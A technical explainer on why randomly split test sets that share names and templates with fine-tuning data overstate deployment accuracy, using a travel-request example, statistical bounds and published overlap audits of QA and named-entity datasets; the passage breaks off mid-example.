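# Why test sets that share their vocabulary with the training data overstate how fine-tuned models perform in deployment

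## What a held-out test set is and how it can share every word with training

A held-out test set is the part of a labelled dataset that developers keep out of training and use afterwards to estimate how well a machine-learning model will do on inputs it has not seen. They use the estimate to decide whether to release the model, which of two candidates to prefer, and what accuracy to promise a customer. Developers usually choose the held-out part at random, so it tends to contain the same names, labels and phrases as the rest of the dataset. Each test example is then a new combination of parts the model saw in training. The effect is strongest when the whole dataset is built from a limited stock of names and sentence patterns, as fine-tuning data often is.

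### Fine-tuning and the random split

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on examples of one task, each of them an input paired with the output the developer wants. The change can be drastic. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, wanted a model that turns plain questions about an image classifier into SQL, the standard language for database queries. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, 0.2% of the queries returned the right result before fine-tuning and 95.2% after it. (Much of the early failure was one of form: only 3.2% of the untuned model's outputs were valid SQL at all.)

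Data is usually divided into three sets. The model learns from the training set, the validation set guides choices such as how long to train, and the test set stays untouched until the end. A random split assigns each example by chance, in proportions such as 80/20 or 80/10/10, which the survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists as standard options. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) observes that for decades the field commonly required only that training and test data differ.

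A random split gives the training and test sets the same distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting an input x whose correct output is y, apart from chance variation. Such a test set is called in-distribution. The developer, however, wants to know how accurate the model will be on the inputs people send once it is in use. Using the test score to predict this accuracy assumes that those inputs follow the same distribution, which shuffling the dataset does not ensure. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert et al., 2020) therefore distinguishes the corpus that happens to have annotations from the data on which users would expect a system to work.

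A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), the distribution of inputs, p(x), can change while p(y|x), the rule that maps an input to its correct output, stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues call this by its standard name, covariate shift, and it is the kind that matters most here. For example, a user might ask for a flight to a city that is missing from the training data, which makes the request new but leaves the task the same.

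The assumption can fail by a noticeable margin, including in fields other than language. In *ReLaG* (2026), which presents a method for splitting datasets with related items, a model predicted a property of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Its predictions had a correlation with the true values of 0.86 on a random test set and 0.74 on separate data chosen to represent production. In the random test set, 98.4% of the items had a close relative in the training set.

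### A travel-request model

Suppose a developer wants a small model to read a travel request and return the destination, so that "I need a flight to Lisbon on 4 March" gives "Lisbon". She has no real requests yet, so she writes a generator that fills in 40 sentence templates, such as "I need a flight to [city] on [date]", using a list of 200 city names. She wants 10,000 different sentences, and the templates and cities alone would give only 40 × 200 = 8,000, so she includes a date slot as well. She draws the 10,000 sentences at random, fine-tunes the model on 8,000 and keeps the other 2,000 for the test.

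Each city appears in about 50 of the 10,000 sentences, and each sentence has a 0.8 probability of being in the training set. The chance that a given city is missing from the 2,000 test sentences is therefore 0.8^50, about 1 in 70,000, and the chance that it is missing from the training set is 0.2^50, about 1 in 10^35. So all 200 cities are in the training set, and almost certainly in the test set too. The same is true of the 40 templates, which each have about 250 sentences.

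The model scores 100%. After the developer releases it, users ask for Windhoek and Tbilisi, which were not on her list. They also write requests like "anything cheap to Tbilisi next wk?", which fits none of her templates. The test contains no such requests, so the model's accuracy on them could be anywhere from 0 to 100% and the test score would be the same.

Real projects look much like this. Vasu and Mangannavar made their 50,000 training pairs from 24 query templates, 150 object names and 35 types of scene. The 95.2% comes from 500 new queries about the same dataset. On another image database, with the same mix of templates but no object names in common with the first, the model scored 89.6%. That is a modest loss, and the training method aimed to discourage the model from memorising names, so new names do not necessarily do great damage. Misspellings such as "bedrrom" and "kitchn" in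 the familiar queries lowered the score more, to 79.6%. The developers could not have predicted from the original test which of these changes would hurt.

Models can also easily get perfect scores on generated data. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) built synthetic receipt entries with typing errors and trained seven models on them from scratch. Without the typing errors, all seven scored a perfect F1 (a measure that combines missed items and false alarms) in every run, because the key phrases alone were enough to tell the classes apart.

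Training and test data can sometimes share names without causing a problem. If the developer works for an airline that flies to exactly those 200 cities, a test on those cities is the right test, at least as far as names go. Similarly, one common protocol for evaluating recommender systems deliberately puts part of each user's history in the training set and part in the test set. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* notes that evaluators often prefer this protocol when test users have to be represented in the training data. Shared names become a problem when the deployed model will receive names that aren't on the list and the developer reads the score as if it covered them.

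### Duplicates, paraphrases and shared parts

Someone who checks a test set for overlap with the training set may be looking for any of three things, and people often confuse them.

The crudest form of overlap is duplication, where the same example appears in both the training and test sets and a model can answer by recall. The travel developer ruled this out by drawing 10,000 different sentences, but many datasets do contain duplicates. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 35.2% of the test portion of RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents for training document classifiers, has a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training portion. The rate for the validation portion is almost the same, 35.38%, which suggests that the overlap comes from how people assembled the collection rather than from an unlucky split. It also means that validation scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

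Next come near-paraphrases, pairs of examples that differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) reproduces two image captions that differ only by an article and a full stop. The difference can also be large enough for an automatic check to miss. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) describes a file of 149,195 original posts together with rewritten versions of some of them. A random split put versions of the same post on both sides. A search for near-duplicates, which compared short sequences of text, caught the close copies but missed the versions that had been reworded more heavily. The remedy was to trace each rewritten post to its original, keep it in the training set if the original was there, and remove it if the original was in the validation or test set.

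The travel data also contains near-copies, even though its 10,000 sentences are all different. There are 8,000 combinations of template and city, and 8,000 training sentences. The probability that no training sentence has the same combination as a given test sentence is (1 − 1/8,000)^8,000, or about 0.37. So for about 63% of the test sentences, the training set contains a sentence that differs only in the date.

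If the developer finds and deletes those sentences, about 740 test sentences remain, each a combination of template and city that the model never trained on. But every one still uses a city and a template from the training set. The rest of the argument concerns this kind of overlap, in which different examples are built from the same parts. The developer can't remove it by deleting the examples that have it, because all 2,000 examples do.

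Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the same situation in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They were training a detector to recognize wrong answers from language models, using a dataset with several questions about each person. An ordinary 80/20 split repeated no row but put questions about the same people on both sides, so the detector could learn regularities about a person instead of general signs of error. They call this entity-level data leakage, where an entity is a particular thing that a text names, such as a person, a city or a product.

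How far apart duplication and shared parts can lie is clearest where someone has counted both. In conditional semantic similarity, a model rates how alike two sentences are in a stated respect, which is the condition. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) gives these overlaps for the original training and test sets of that task:

| What occurs in both training and test | Share of the test side |
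|---|---|
| The whole example (two sentences and a condition) | 0.042% |
| The pair of sentences | 0.38% |
| One sentence with its condition | 1.96% |
| A single sentence | 27.08% |
| A condition | 40.75% |

The first row shows only two repeated examples, so by that measure the test set is practically clean, but the last row shows that two fifths of its conditions also appear in the training data. These counts measure exposure, and an experiment is needed to find how much that exposure inflates a score. Image data has the same pattern. Almost half of the samples in Composite, a set of human ratings of captions, show an image that is also in the training set of another collection, Spica, yet *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* finds only one duplicated sample among them.

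Removing exact repeats may therefore change the score very little. About a quarter of the strings in Beskorovainyi's released data are repeats of others. The best model scored 0.997 on the whole test set and 0.996 on the items that did not occur in training. These two scores alone can't show whether the model did well without relying on the repeats or whether the remaining items used the same phrases as the training data. If they did use the same phrases, the second score is hardly more independent of the training data than the first.

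### What "unseen" means and what a developer can hold out

Here, an unseen city is one that does not occur in the fine-tuning data. The model may well have read about Tbilisi thousands of times in pretraining. Hupkes and colleagues treat the data for pretraining, fine-tuning and testing as three distributions. A shift can arise between any two of them, and the relevant one here is between fine-tuning and testing. This definition is practical because a developer can search her own 8,000 sentences, whereas pretraining collections are very large and often not public. It also affects how to interpret a failure. If the fine-tuned model cannot extract "Tbilisi", ignorance of the city is unlikely to be the reason, and the fine-tuning is a more likely cause.

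To test on unseen items on purpose, a developer changes the unit of splitting, which is whatever goes whole to one side. In a random split the unit is the single example. She could assign cities to sides in its place, and she has other options too:

- Words. A lexical split keeps the relevant words of the test set out of training. "New York" and "New Orleans" then have to go to the same side, because they share "New".
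- Entities. In an entity-disjoint split no entity from the test set occurs in training. "Bombay" and "Mumbai" go together here, though they have no word in common.
- Label wording. If the model sorted requests into categories and received the category names as part of its input, the test could use names that training did not, say "call off a trip" for "cancellation".
- Templates. All sentences from 30 patterns go to training and all from the other 10 to the test.
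- Sources. Requests from one travel agency or website serve for training, those from another for the test.
- Time periods. The model trains on last year's requests and faces this year's.

The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) points out that the choice determines which kind of generalisation the test measures. Shared sources are easy to overlook when no visible item repeats. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of the UCR archive of time series, counts a split as leaking if the same subject, device or recording session contributes to both sides. A model can then pass by recognising the source, regardless of what it has learned about the classes.

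The overlap between a test set and its training data depends on the unit being compared. In *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?*, Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026) measured overlap in collections of biomedical text at four levels: all words, the words inside entity names, the complete names, and the identifiers of the concepts the names refer to. They divided the number of items found in both training and test data by the number found in either. In CellLink, a collection about cell types, the overlap is 9.1% for complete names, 27.9% for the words inside them and 40.6% for concepts. Biologists form names such as "resting NK cells" from familiar words, so a test set can contain a new name whose words and concept already appear in the training data.

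Calling a test set "disjoint" from the training data therefore means little unless the reader knows which unit was compared. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example from autoformalization, the translation of problems in ordinary language into formal ones. No problem identifier in the 950-row benchmark occurred in the training data, but a comparison of the problem text showed that 298 rows (31.4%) repeated a training statement word for word, because the same problems had been given new identifiers. The repeats raised the overall score by only 0.006, but a check of identifiers alone would have missed them.

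## Why a perfect score says nothing about names the test never contains

The travel developer's model answered all 2,000 test sentences correctly. This is evidence of how well it handles one kind of request, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that evidence is and where it stops applying.

### What 2,000 correct answers establish

If the model's true error rate on sentences from the generator is p, its chance of getting n independent sentences all right is (1 − p)^n. A perfect score therefore makes large values of p implausible. The upper limit on p is usually set at the error rate that would give a perfect score 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is about 3/n, or 0.15% for n = 2,000.

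Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is commonly used in drug safety when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that recording no events does not show that a treatment never causes the effect, and gives 3/n as the upper limit for samples larger than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the limit applies to the patient population in the trial, and adds that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group. For a subgroup, n is the number of patients in it.

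For the travel model, the subgroup of interest is requests that name a city outside the developer's list. The test contains none of them, so n = 0 and there is no limit to calculate. More data from the same generator wouldn't help. A perfect score on 200,000 sentences would push the limit for listed cities down to 0.0015% and leave the other cities exactly where they were. (The rule also needs independent items, which is doubtful when many of them share an entity and the reader wants a conclusion about entities in general.)

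### Seen and unseen requests

Let u be the novelty rate, the share of deployment requests with something in them that is absent from the fine-tuning data. For now, the only new thing is the city. Accuracy in deployment is then a weighted average:

accuracy in deployment = (1 − u) · a_seen + u · a_unseen

Here a_seen is the accuracy on requests with listed cities and a_unseen the accuracy on the rest. In the random test u is 0, so the second term vanishes and the score estimates only a_seen. Suppose a quarter of real requests name an unlisted city and the model gets 60% of those right. Its accuracy in deployment is then 0.75 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90, so one request in ten goes wrong, although the developer promised 100% accuracy.

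The test overstates accuracy by u · (a_seen − a_unseen), here 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. The problem matters only if both factors are large. If only 2% of requests named new cities, the same weakness would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. In Vasu and Mangannavar's image-query project, accuracy was 5.6 points lower on a database that shared no object names with the training data, so if a quarter of the queries were of that kind, overall accuracy would fall by 1.4 points. Without a_unseen, the developer can say only that accuracy lies between 0.75, if the model fails on every new city, and 1.00.

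The untested share of requests grows if wording can be new as well. Suppose 40% of users write in a way that fits none of the 40 templates, and that these users are as likely as others to ask for an unlisted city. Then only 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of requests have both a familiar city and a familiar template. The test measured accuracy only on requests of that kind, so u is 55% when it includes new wording as well as new cities.

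The generated data has u = 0 because its cities come from a closed list, not because it was split at random. If the developer had collected 10,000 real requests and split those at random, some cities would have appeared only in the test set, roughly as often as new cities would appear in later requests. The overall score would then have included them in about the right proportion, though it would still not have shown a_unseen separately.

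### Models that tie on the test

A model that gets every listed city right may still have a low a_unseen, because several methods fit the training data. One model could memorise the 200 cities and return whichever of them occurs in the request. Another could learn the 40 templates and return whatever stands in the city slot, without using the list. A third could infer from the meaning of the request where the user wants to go. All three score 100% on both the training set and the test set.

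| Request | City list | Template slot | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need a flight to Lisbon on 4 March" | right | right | right |
| "I need a flight to Windhoek on 4 March" | wrong | right | right |
| "anything cheap to Lisbon next wk?" | right | wrong | right |
| "anything cheap to Tbilisi next wk?" | wrong | wrong | right |

Every test sentence is of the kind in the first row. The other rows show that a model can handle new names but fail on new wording, or the reverse. A real fine-tuned model is probably a mixture of the three, and we can't tell the proportions from the test score. The first two are plausible. Hupkes and colleagues cite a series of studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits may have relied on simple heuristics or memorisation.

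In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification, which means that a training pipeline can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They treat a test on a random held-out set as a contract about average performance on future data from that distribution, and all of these predictors fulfil it. Which one the developer gets depends on choices that nobody made in order to pick between them, such as the random numbers at the start of training.

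Their simplest example comes from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. The pairs β = 0.4, D = 5 and β = 0.3, D = 10 both give 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair, the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 30%. More early data of the same kind would not show which pair is right. Similarly, a listed city and a familiar template always occur together in the travel data, so their effects cannot be separated using that data.

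D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more widely discussed problem, in which a shortcut improves the test score. They mention a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so a model that ignored them would have done worse on the test. For the travel model, however, a version that goes by meaning also scores 100%, so the developer could have it without giving up any test accuracy. The data lacks what statisticians call positivity, the requirement that every relevant combination has some chance of occurring, because no sentence puts an unlisted city in a familiar template.

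In the paper's experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed, checked that the copies tied on the ordinary test, and then compared them on something else. The closest case to unseen names concerns photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. The copies differed more from one another on the new camera than on the standard test. Part of that could be noise, since there were only 287 images from the new camera against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference remained significant after allowing for sample size (p = 0.007). For two of the copies, they also plotted predicted probabilities against the actual frequency of disease. The two curves were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but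 clearly different for the new one.

They found the same with language. They pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Test accuracy across the 100 models ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965. They then gave the models sentences in which the pronoun could refer to a profession. Each sentence contained enough clues to work out the answer, but the models' choices still correlated with the actual share of women in the profession, by 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the model. A model's test accuracy barely predicted how strong that correlation was (rank correlation 0.08, confidence interval −0.13 to 0.28).

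These results show that tied models can behave differently off the test distribution, but not that fine-tuned models usually memorise names. BERT is small by current standards, and a developer today starts from a model trained on many thousands of place names in many kinds of sentence, which may well favour the third column of the table. The modest loss that Vasu and Mangannavar measured fits this more hopeful reading. But the developer can't tell from a perfect score whether her model has memorised the names.

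### Estimating how much of the traffic is new

The novelty rate, u, is much easier to measure than a_unseen because it requires neither correct answers from the model nor training. If the developer has 1,000 real requests, she can check whether each city is in her list. If 250 are missing, u is about 25%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.7 percentage points. Someone has to identify the city in each request first, and the model under test should not be used for this.

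A different question is how much novelty will be left after she adds those 1,000 requests to the training data. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an answer from the sample alone. Count the items that occur exactly once, and divide by the total number of items:

estimated chance that the next item is new = (number of items seen once) / (number of all items)

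If we remove one request at random from the sample of 1,000, its city is missing from the other 999 exactly when that city occurred only once. The chance of this is the share of requests whose city occurred once. The next request to arrive has nearly the same chance of naming a city that isn't in the sample.

Suppose 120 of the 1,000 requests name a city that occurs nowhere else in the sample. A model fine-tuned on these requests alone would then meet a new city in about 12% of later requests. But perhaps 30 of those 120 cities are already on the developer's list of 200. That leaves 90, so if she trains on both the generated sentences and the real requests, the share of later requests that name a new city should fall from 25% to about 9%. It won't reach zero, because a few popular destinations account for many of the requests and the rest are spread across many rare ones.

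The same formula is useless on the generated data. Each city occurs about 50 times in the 10,000 sentences, so no city occurs just once and the estimate is 0/10,000. This is correct for the generator, which draws from a closed list and can't produce a new city, but the estimate describes only the process that produced the sample. A developer who runs it on her training set to check whether she has enough cities will get zero whether her list has 20 cities or 200.

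Real requests can also mislead, though less severely, because the formula assumes independent draws from a stable distribution. If one customer asks about Windhoek five times in an afternoon, the city no longer counts as a one-off, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also doesn't account for a new route or a change of season.

### Reweighting the test set

Another idea is to keep the old test set and correct for the difference between the two distributions. Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, the correction has a simple form. Write c(x) = 1 if the model gets request x right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Then

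accuracy in deployment = Σ p_deploy(x) · c(x) = Σ p_train(x) · [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] · c(x)

The second sum is an average over the training distribution, and so over the random test set, with each item weighted by the ratio in the brackets. If Lisbon makes up 5% of real requests but only 0.5% of test sentences, each Lisbon sentence has a weight of 10.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applies this identity to model fitting. In large samples, it yields the best weights when the model is too simple to represent the true relationship, but unweighted fitting is best when the model can represent it. Even when training needs no weights, an average test score can still need them, because the model may be better on some inputs than on others.

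In cross-validation, a developer repeatedly holds out part of the training data and tests on it. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proved in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* that if one example is held out at a time and each error is multiplied by its importance weight, the estimate is correct on average for the new distribution (strictly, for a model trained on one example fewer). This is true of any model and any measure of error. In a small demonstration, they fitted straight lines to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and future inputs centred on 2. When they used ordinary cross-validation to choose a setting of the method, the average error on future inputs was 0.356. With weighted cross-validation it was 0.077, close to the 0.069 that the best possible choice would have given.

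The proof assumes that the ratio is known and finite, but for Windhoek the ratio is undefined because p_train is 0. The weights work only if the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs that can occur under it, contains the support of the deployment distribution. Sugiyama and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean "weak" extrapolation, into regions with few training examples, so their method does not cover regions with none.

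In the travel example, only listed cities occur in the test set, so the weights add up to 0.75, the share of deployment that those cities cover. If the model gets every test sentence right, its weighted accuracy is 0.75 and its weighted error rate is 0. The two should add up to 1, and the missing 0.25 is u. The accuracy figure counts all the unlisted cities as failures, while the error rate counts them all as successes. If the developer rescales the weights to add up to 1, as people often do, the accuracy becomes 1.00 and the gap is hidden.

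She might try to get round this by replacing every city with a placeholder before computing the weights, so that "a flight to Windhoek" and "a flight to Lisbon" count as the same input. The ratio is then finite. But this assumes that the model does equally well on both, which is what she was trying to find out. Reweighting can correct a_seen for a different mix of familiar cities, and it has nothing to work with for a_unseen. (Søgaard and colleagues also reject it on empirical grounds, after testing models on new samples of text.)

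### A bound on the error in deployment

There is a theory that does cover inputs with no counterpart in training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source domain S, from which the labelled training data comes, and a target domain T, where the model will work. A domain here is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them. The theory deals with yes/no classification. For every classifier h in a given class H,

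ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The terms are:

- ε_T(h), the error rate of h in the target domain, which the developer wants to know.
- ε_S(h), its error rate in the source domain. The random test estimates this one.
- d(S, T), a measure of how far apart the domains are. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree in S with how often they disagree in T. Twice the largest difference that any pair can produce is d. (The authors call it the HΔH-divergence.)
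- λ, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if at least one classifier does well in both domains.

The travel model fits this framework if its task is reduced to deciding whether the marked word in a request is the destination. In this example, the marked word is an unlisted city in a familiar template in 25% of deployed cases, and the other 75% look like the training data. The city-list model and the template-slot model never disagree in the source domain but disagree on that 25% in the target domain. No pair of models can have a disagreement rate that changes more between the domains, so d = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The template-slot model makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ = 0. A model with a source error of 0 therefore has a target error of at most 0 + 0.25 + 0 = 25%, which is the same worst case of 0.75 accuracy as before.

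The bound stays finite where the weights did not because it depends on disagreement between classifiers, not on a ratio of probabilities. Ben-David and colleagues point out that inputs outside the training support add to d only if classifiers disagree about them. If every classifier in a class H treated all city names alike, no two of them could agree on Lisbon and disagree on Windhoek, so d would be 0 and the perfect test score would carry over in full to new names. In this sense, d measures underspecification, or how much the training data has left open.

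In practice, the two extra terms are hard to measure. One way to estimate a simpler version of d is to mix unlabelled text from both domains and train a classifier to tell which domain each piece came from. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart the domains are. When Søgaard and colleagues ran such a check on newspaper text, a simple classifier could tell two sections of the same corpus apart with 64% accuracy, and one of those sections from a new sample with 69%. Some separability is therefore normal even within one corpus, and high accuracy shows that the domains differ but not that the difference hurts performance.

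Estimating λ requires correct labels from the target domain, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with enough of these labels would hardly need the theory. In their own experiment, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that λ was negligible. That was reasonable, since "excellent" is praise whether the review is of a book or a deep fryer. Treating λ as negligible for city names is also an assumption, though probably a reasonable one.

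The bound is also very loose. When the paper's clothing-review classifier was trained on reviews of books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. The paper says its curves were not meant as numerical estimates of the true error, though they ordered the sources correctly, with more distant sources giving higher errors. The full theorem also contains a term for the limited size of the samples, 4 · √[(2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m], where v measures the complexity of H, m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. For the paper's linear classifier (v = 1,601), with 5,000 reviews per domain and δ = 0.05, this term is about 9.7, though an error rate can't exceed 1. The paper's approximation leaves the term out on the grounds that the samples were large. A modern language model is far more complex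 than a linear classifier, so the full bound has no numerical use for a fine-tuned one.

Even with the idealised version, the developer can't tell which model she has. The right-hand side is 25% for both the city-list model and the template-slot model, because all three terms are the same, but their true error rates in this example are 25% and 0 respectively. She can get u and a rough idea of d from unlabelled requests, but she can only distinguish the two models using requests for unlisted cities, with their correct answers. A small number of these is enough to detect a serious weakness. If a_unseen is 0.60, the chance that the model answers 20 of them correctly is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. To show with the same confidence as before that the error on new cities is below 1%, she would need about 300, all answered correctly.

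## Audits of existing datasets: how much of the test was already in training

Datasets of real text, unlike the travel developer's generated sentences, usually contain some names that appear only in the test set. An auditor can therefore keep the existing split, mark each test item as seen or unseen in training, and score the two groups separately. The best-known audits date from 2017 to 2021. Their overlap counts still hold because they describe the datasets, but their scores come from models that are now old.

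### Questions with familiar answers

In open-domain question answering, a system receives a factual question with no accompanying text and gives a short answer. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) audits three standard test sets. Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain questions people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA's questions come from trivia websites. All three have random splits, and none contains an exact duplicate question.

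An answer counted as repeated if it was also an answer in the training set, which a program can check by ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. A question counted as repeated if the training set had a paraphrase of it with the same answer, which people checked by hand. Three experts reviewed 1,000 questions from each test set, comparing each question with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. Two people labelled the same sample of 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time.

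| Share of test questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer also in training | 71.7% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Question also in training | 33.6% | 32.5% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA has the highest share of repeated answers partly because its questions have more acceptable answers, an average of 13.7 each compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions, so there are more chances of a match. In a sample of 100 pairs of repeated questions, 81 differed by only one or two words.

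Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems on three groups of test questions. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
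| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Fusion-in-Decoder and RAG search Wikipedia before they answer. T5-11B and BART, which are language models fine-tuned on questions and answers, answer from memory. The last system only returns the answer to the most similar training question, yet its overall score is as good as BART's.

This can happen because repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test (see the first table) and BART answers 67.6% of them correctly. They contribute 22.0 points to its overall accuracy, compared with about 3.2 points from new questions with repeated answers and about 0.3 from the rest. So roughly 86% of BART's correct answers are to reworded versions of training questions. For Fusion-in-Decoder, the best system in the audit, the figure is about 46%.

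The last two columns come closer to the problem of shared vocabulary, because in both, the question is new and only the answer may be familiar. Fusion-in-Decoder loses 14 points between them. BART falls almost to zero, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that it can't produce an answer it didn't see in training. This resembles the model that memorised the list of cities, but RAG, which also uses BART to write its answers, answers 24.8% of the same questions correctly. BART can evidently produce an unfamiliar answer if it has a relevant document, so much of its failure without one is probably due to missing knowledge.

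### Names in running text

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and labelling each one as, say, a person, place or organisation, which is close to what the travel model does. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, trained three systems on news, conversations, weblogs and tweets. They counted a name as seen if the same form occurred as a name in the training part of the same corpus. The share of unseen names in the 19 test sets ranged from 35% to 93%.

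CRFSuite learns only from the annotated training text. Stanford NER uses a similar statistical method with more elaborate features, and SENNA is a neural network that starts from word representations learned on unlabelled text. Each cell below gives F1 on seen names, then on unseen names.

| Test set | Unseen names | CRFSuite | Stanford NER | SENNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL test A, news | 35.1% | 95.6 / 82.6 | 97.6 / 84.7 | 96.9 / 93.9 |
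| ACE, news | 45.3% | 77.8 / 32.2 | 80.8 / 34.9 | 75.3 / 46.3 |
| OntoNotes, news | 45.4% | 92.8 / 67.8 | 95.4 / 70.6 | – |
| ACE, telephone calls | 60.1% | 61.9 / 37.9 | 77.0 / 38.3 | 77.2 / 81.1 |
| MSM 2013, tweets | 69.3% | 79.1 / 65.3 | 84.4 / 66.9 | – |
| MUC 7 test, news | 72.0% | 80.4 / 48.9 | 95.1 / 46.5 | 85.1 / 50.9 |
| ACE, weblogs | 85.3% | 72.3 / 25.6 | 86.1 / 21.1 | 54.1 / 31.1 |

The dashes mark unreliable results. SENNA's published scores for unseen names in those two test sets are identical to Stanford NER's scores for seen names, probably because of a copying error that also affects the paper's averages for SENNA.

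Across all 19 test sets, the average gap between seen and unseen names was 29 points for CRFSuite and 36 for Stanford NER. Most of the gap came from names the systems missed. On the ACE weblogs, Stanford NER found 78% of the seen names and only 13% of the unseen ones. An overall score hides this gap more on some test sets than on others. CoNLL test A had the fewest unseen names and the highest overall scores.

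SENNA's small loss on CoNLL is less impressive than it looks, because its word representations came partly from the same large archive of Reuters news as the CoNLL texts. Many names absent from the annotated training data may therefore have appeared in the unlabelled text. Fine-tuned language models usually have the same advantage.

Tu and Lignos (2021) repeated the comparison in *TMR* ("tough mentions recall") with newer systems, including fine-tuned BERT. A mention is one occurrence of a name with its correct label, and recall is the share of true mentions that a system finds and labels correctly. They measured only recall because, when a system marks something that isn't a name, the error belongs to neither the seen nor the unseen mentions, so it is unclear which group's precision it should lower.

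Their recall figures for BERT are below. Overall recall is a weighted average, so the last column can be calculated from the other three. For English CoNLL, this gives (92.4 − 0.476 × 87.9) / 0.524 = 96.5.

| Test set | Unseen mentions | Recall, all | Recall, unseen | Recall, seen (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL, English (corrected labels) | 47.6% | 92.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 |
| OntoNotes, English | 30.3% | 89.8 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
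| CoNLL, Spanish | 39.6% | 88.9 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| CoNLL, Dutch | 54.6% | 91.7 | 86.7 | 97.7 |

The gaps range from about 9 to 14 points. On an earlier version of the same English CoNLL test, Stanford NER had a 15-point gap in recall, so the gap for fine-tuned BERT seems to be little more than half as large. The comparison is rough because Tu and Lignos corrected some labels and included a fourth class of names. Pretraining appears to help with new names but doesn't remove the problem.

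The measure also separates entirely new names from names whose label has changed. If "Newcastle" is always a city in training and a football club in the test, the name is familiar but the mention counts as unseen. Such mentions are scarce, with only 85 in the English CoNLL test. BERT found 85.3% of them, compared with 88.0% of mentions with entirely new names. In Spanish, the figures were 51.3% and 84.6%, so BERT did much better there on new names than on names it had learned under another label. A travel model could likewise miss "Jordan" as a passenger's name if the word had appeared in training only as a destination.

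A system with higher overall recall can do worse on mentions with a changed label. Flair had higher overall recall than BERT on English CoNLL (93.7% against 92.4%) but found only 78.5% of these mentions.

### Overlap as a matter of degree

A label of "seen" or "unseen" treats "E2F family members" and "E2F family members (1-5)" as two unrelated names. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, used a graded measure. For each test item they searched for the most similar training item and recorded the similarity, then averaged these values over the test set. To compare two texts, they dropped common function words, counted the remaining words and took the cosine of the two sets of counts. If no word occurs twice within a text, the formula is

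similarity = (number of shared words) / √(m · n)

where m and n are the numbers of words left in the two texts.

Suppose, to keep the search short, that the training set consists only of "I need a flight to Lisbon on 4 March". Without "I", "a", "to" and "on", five words remain. The test has two sentences:

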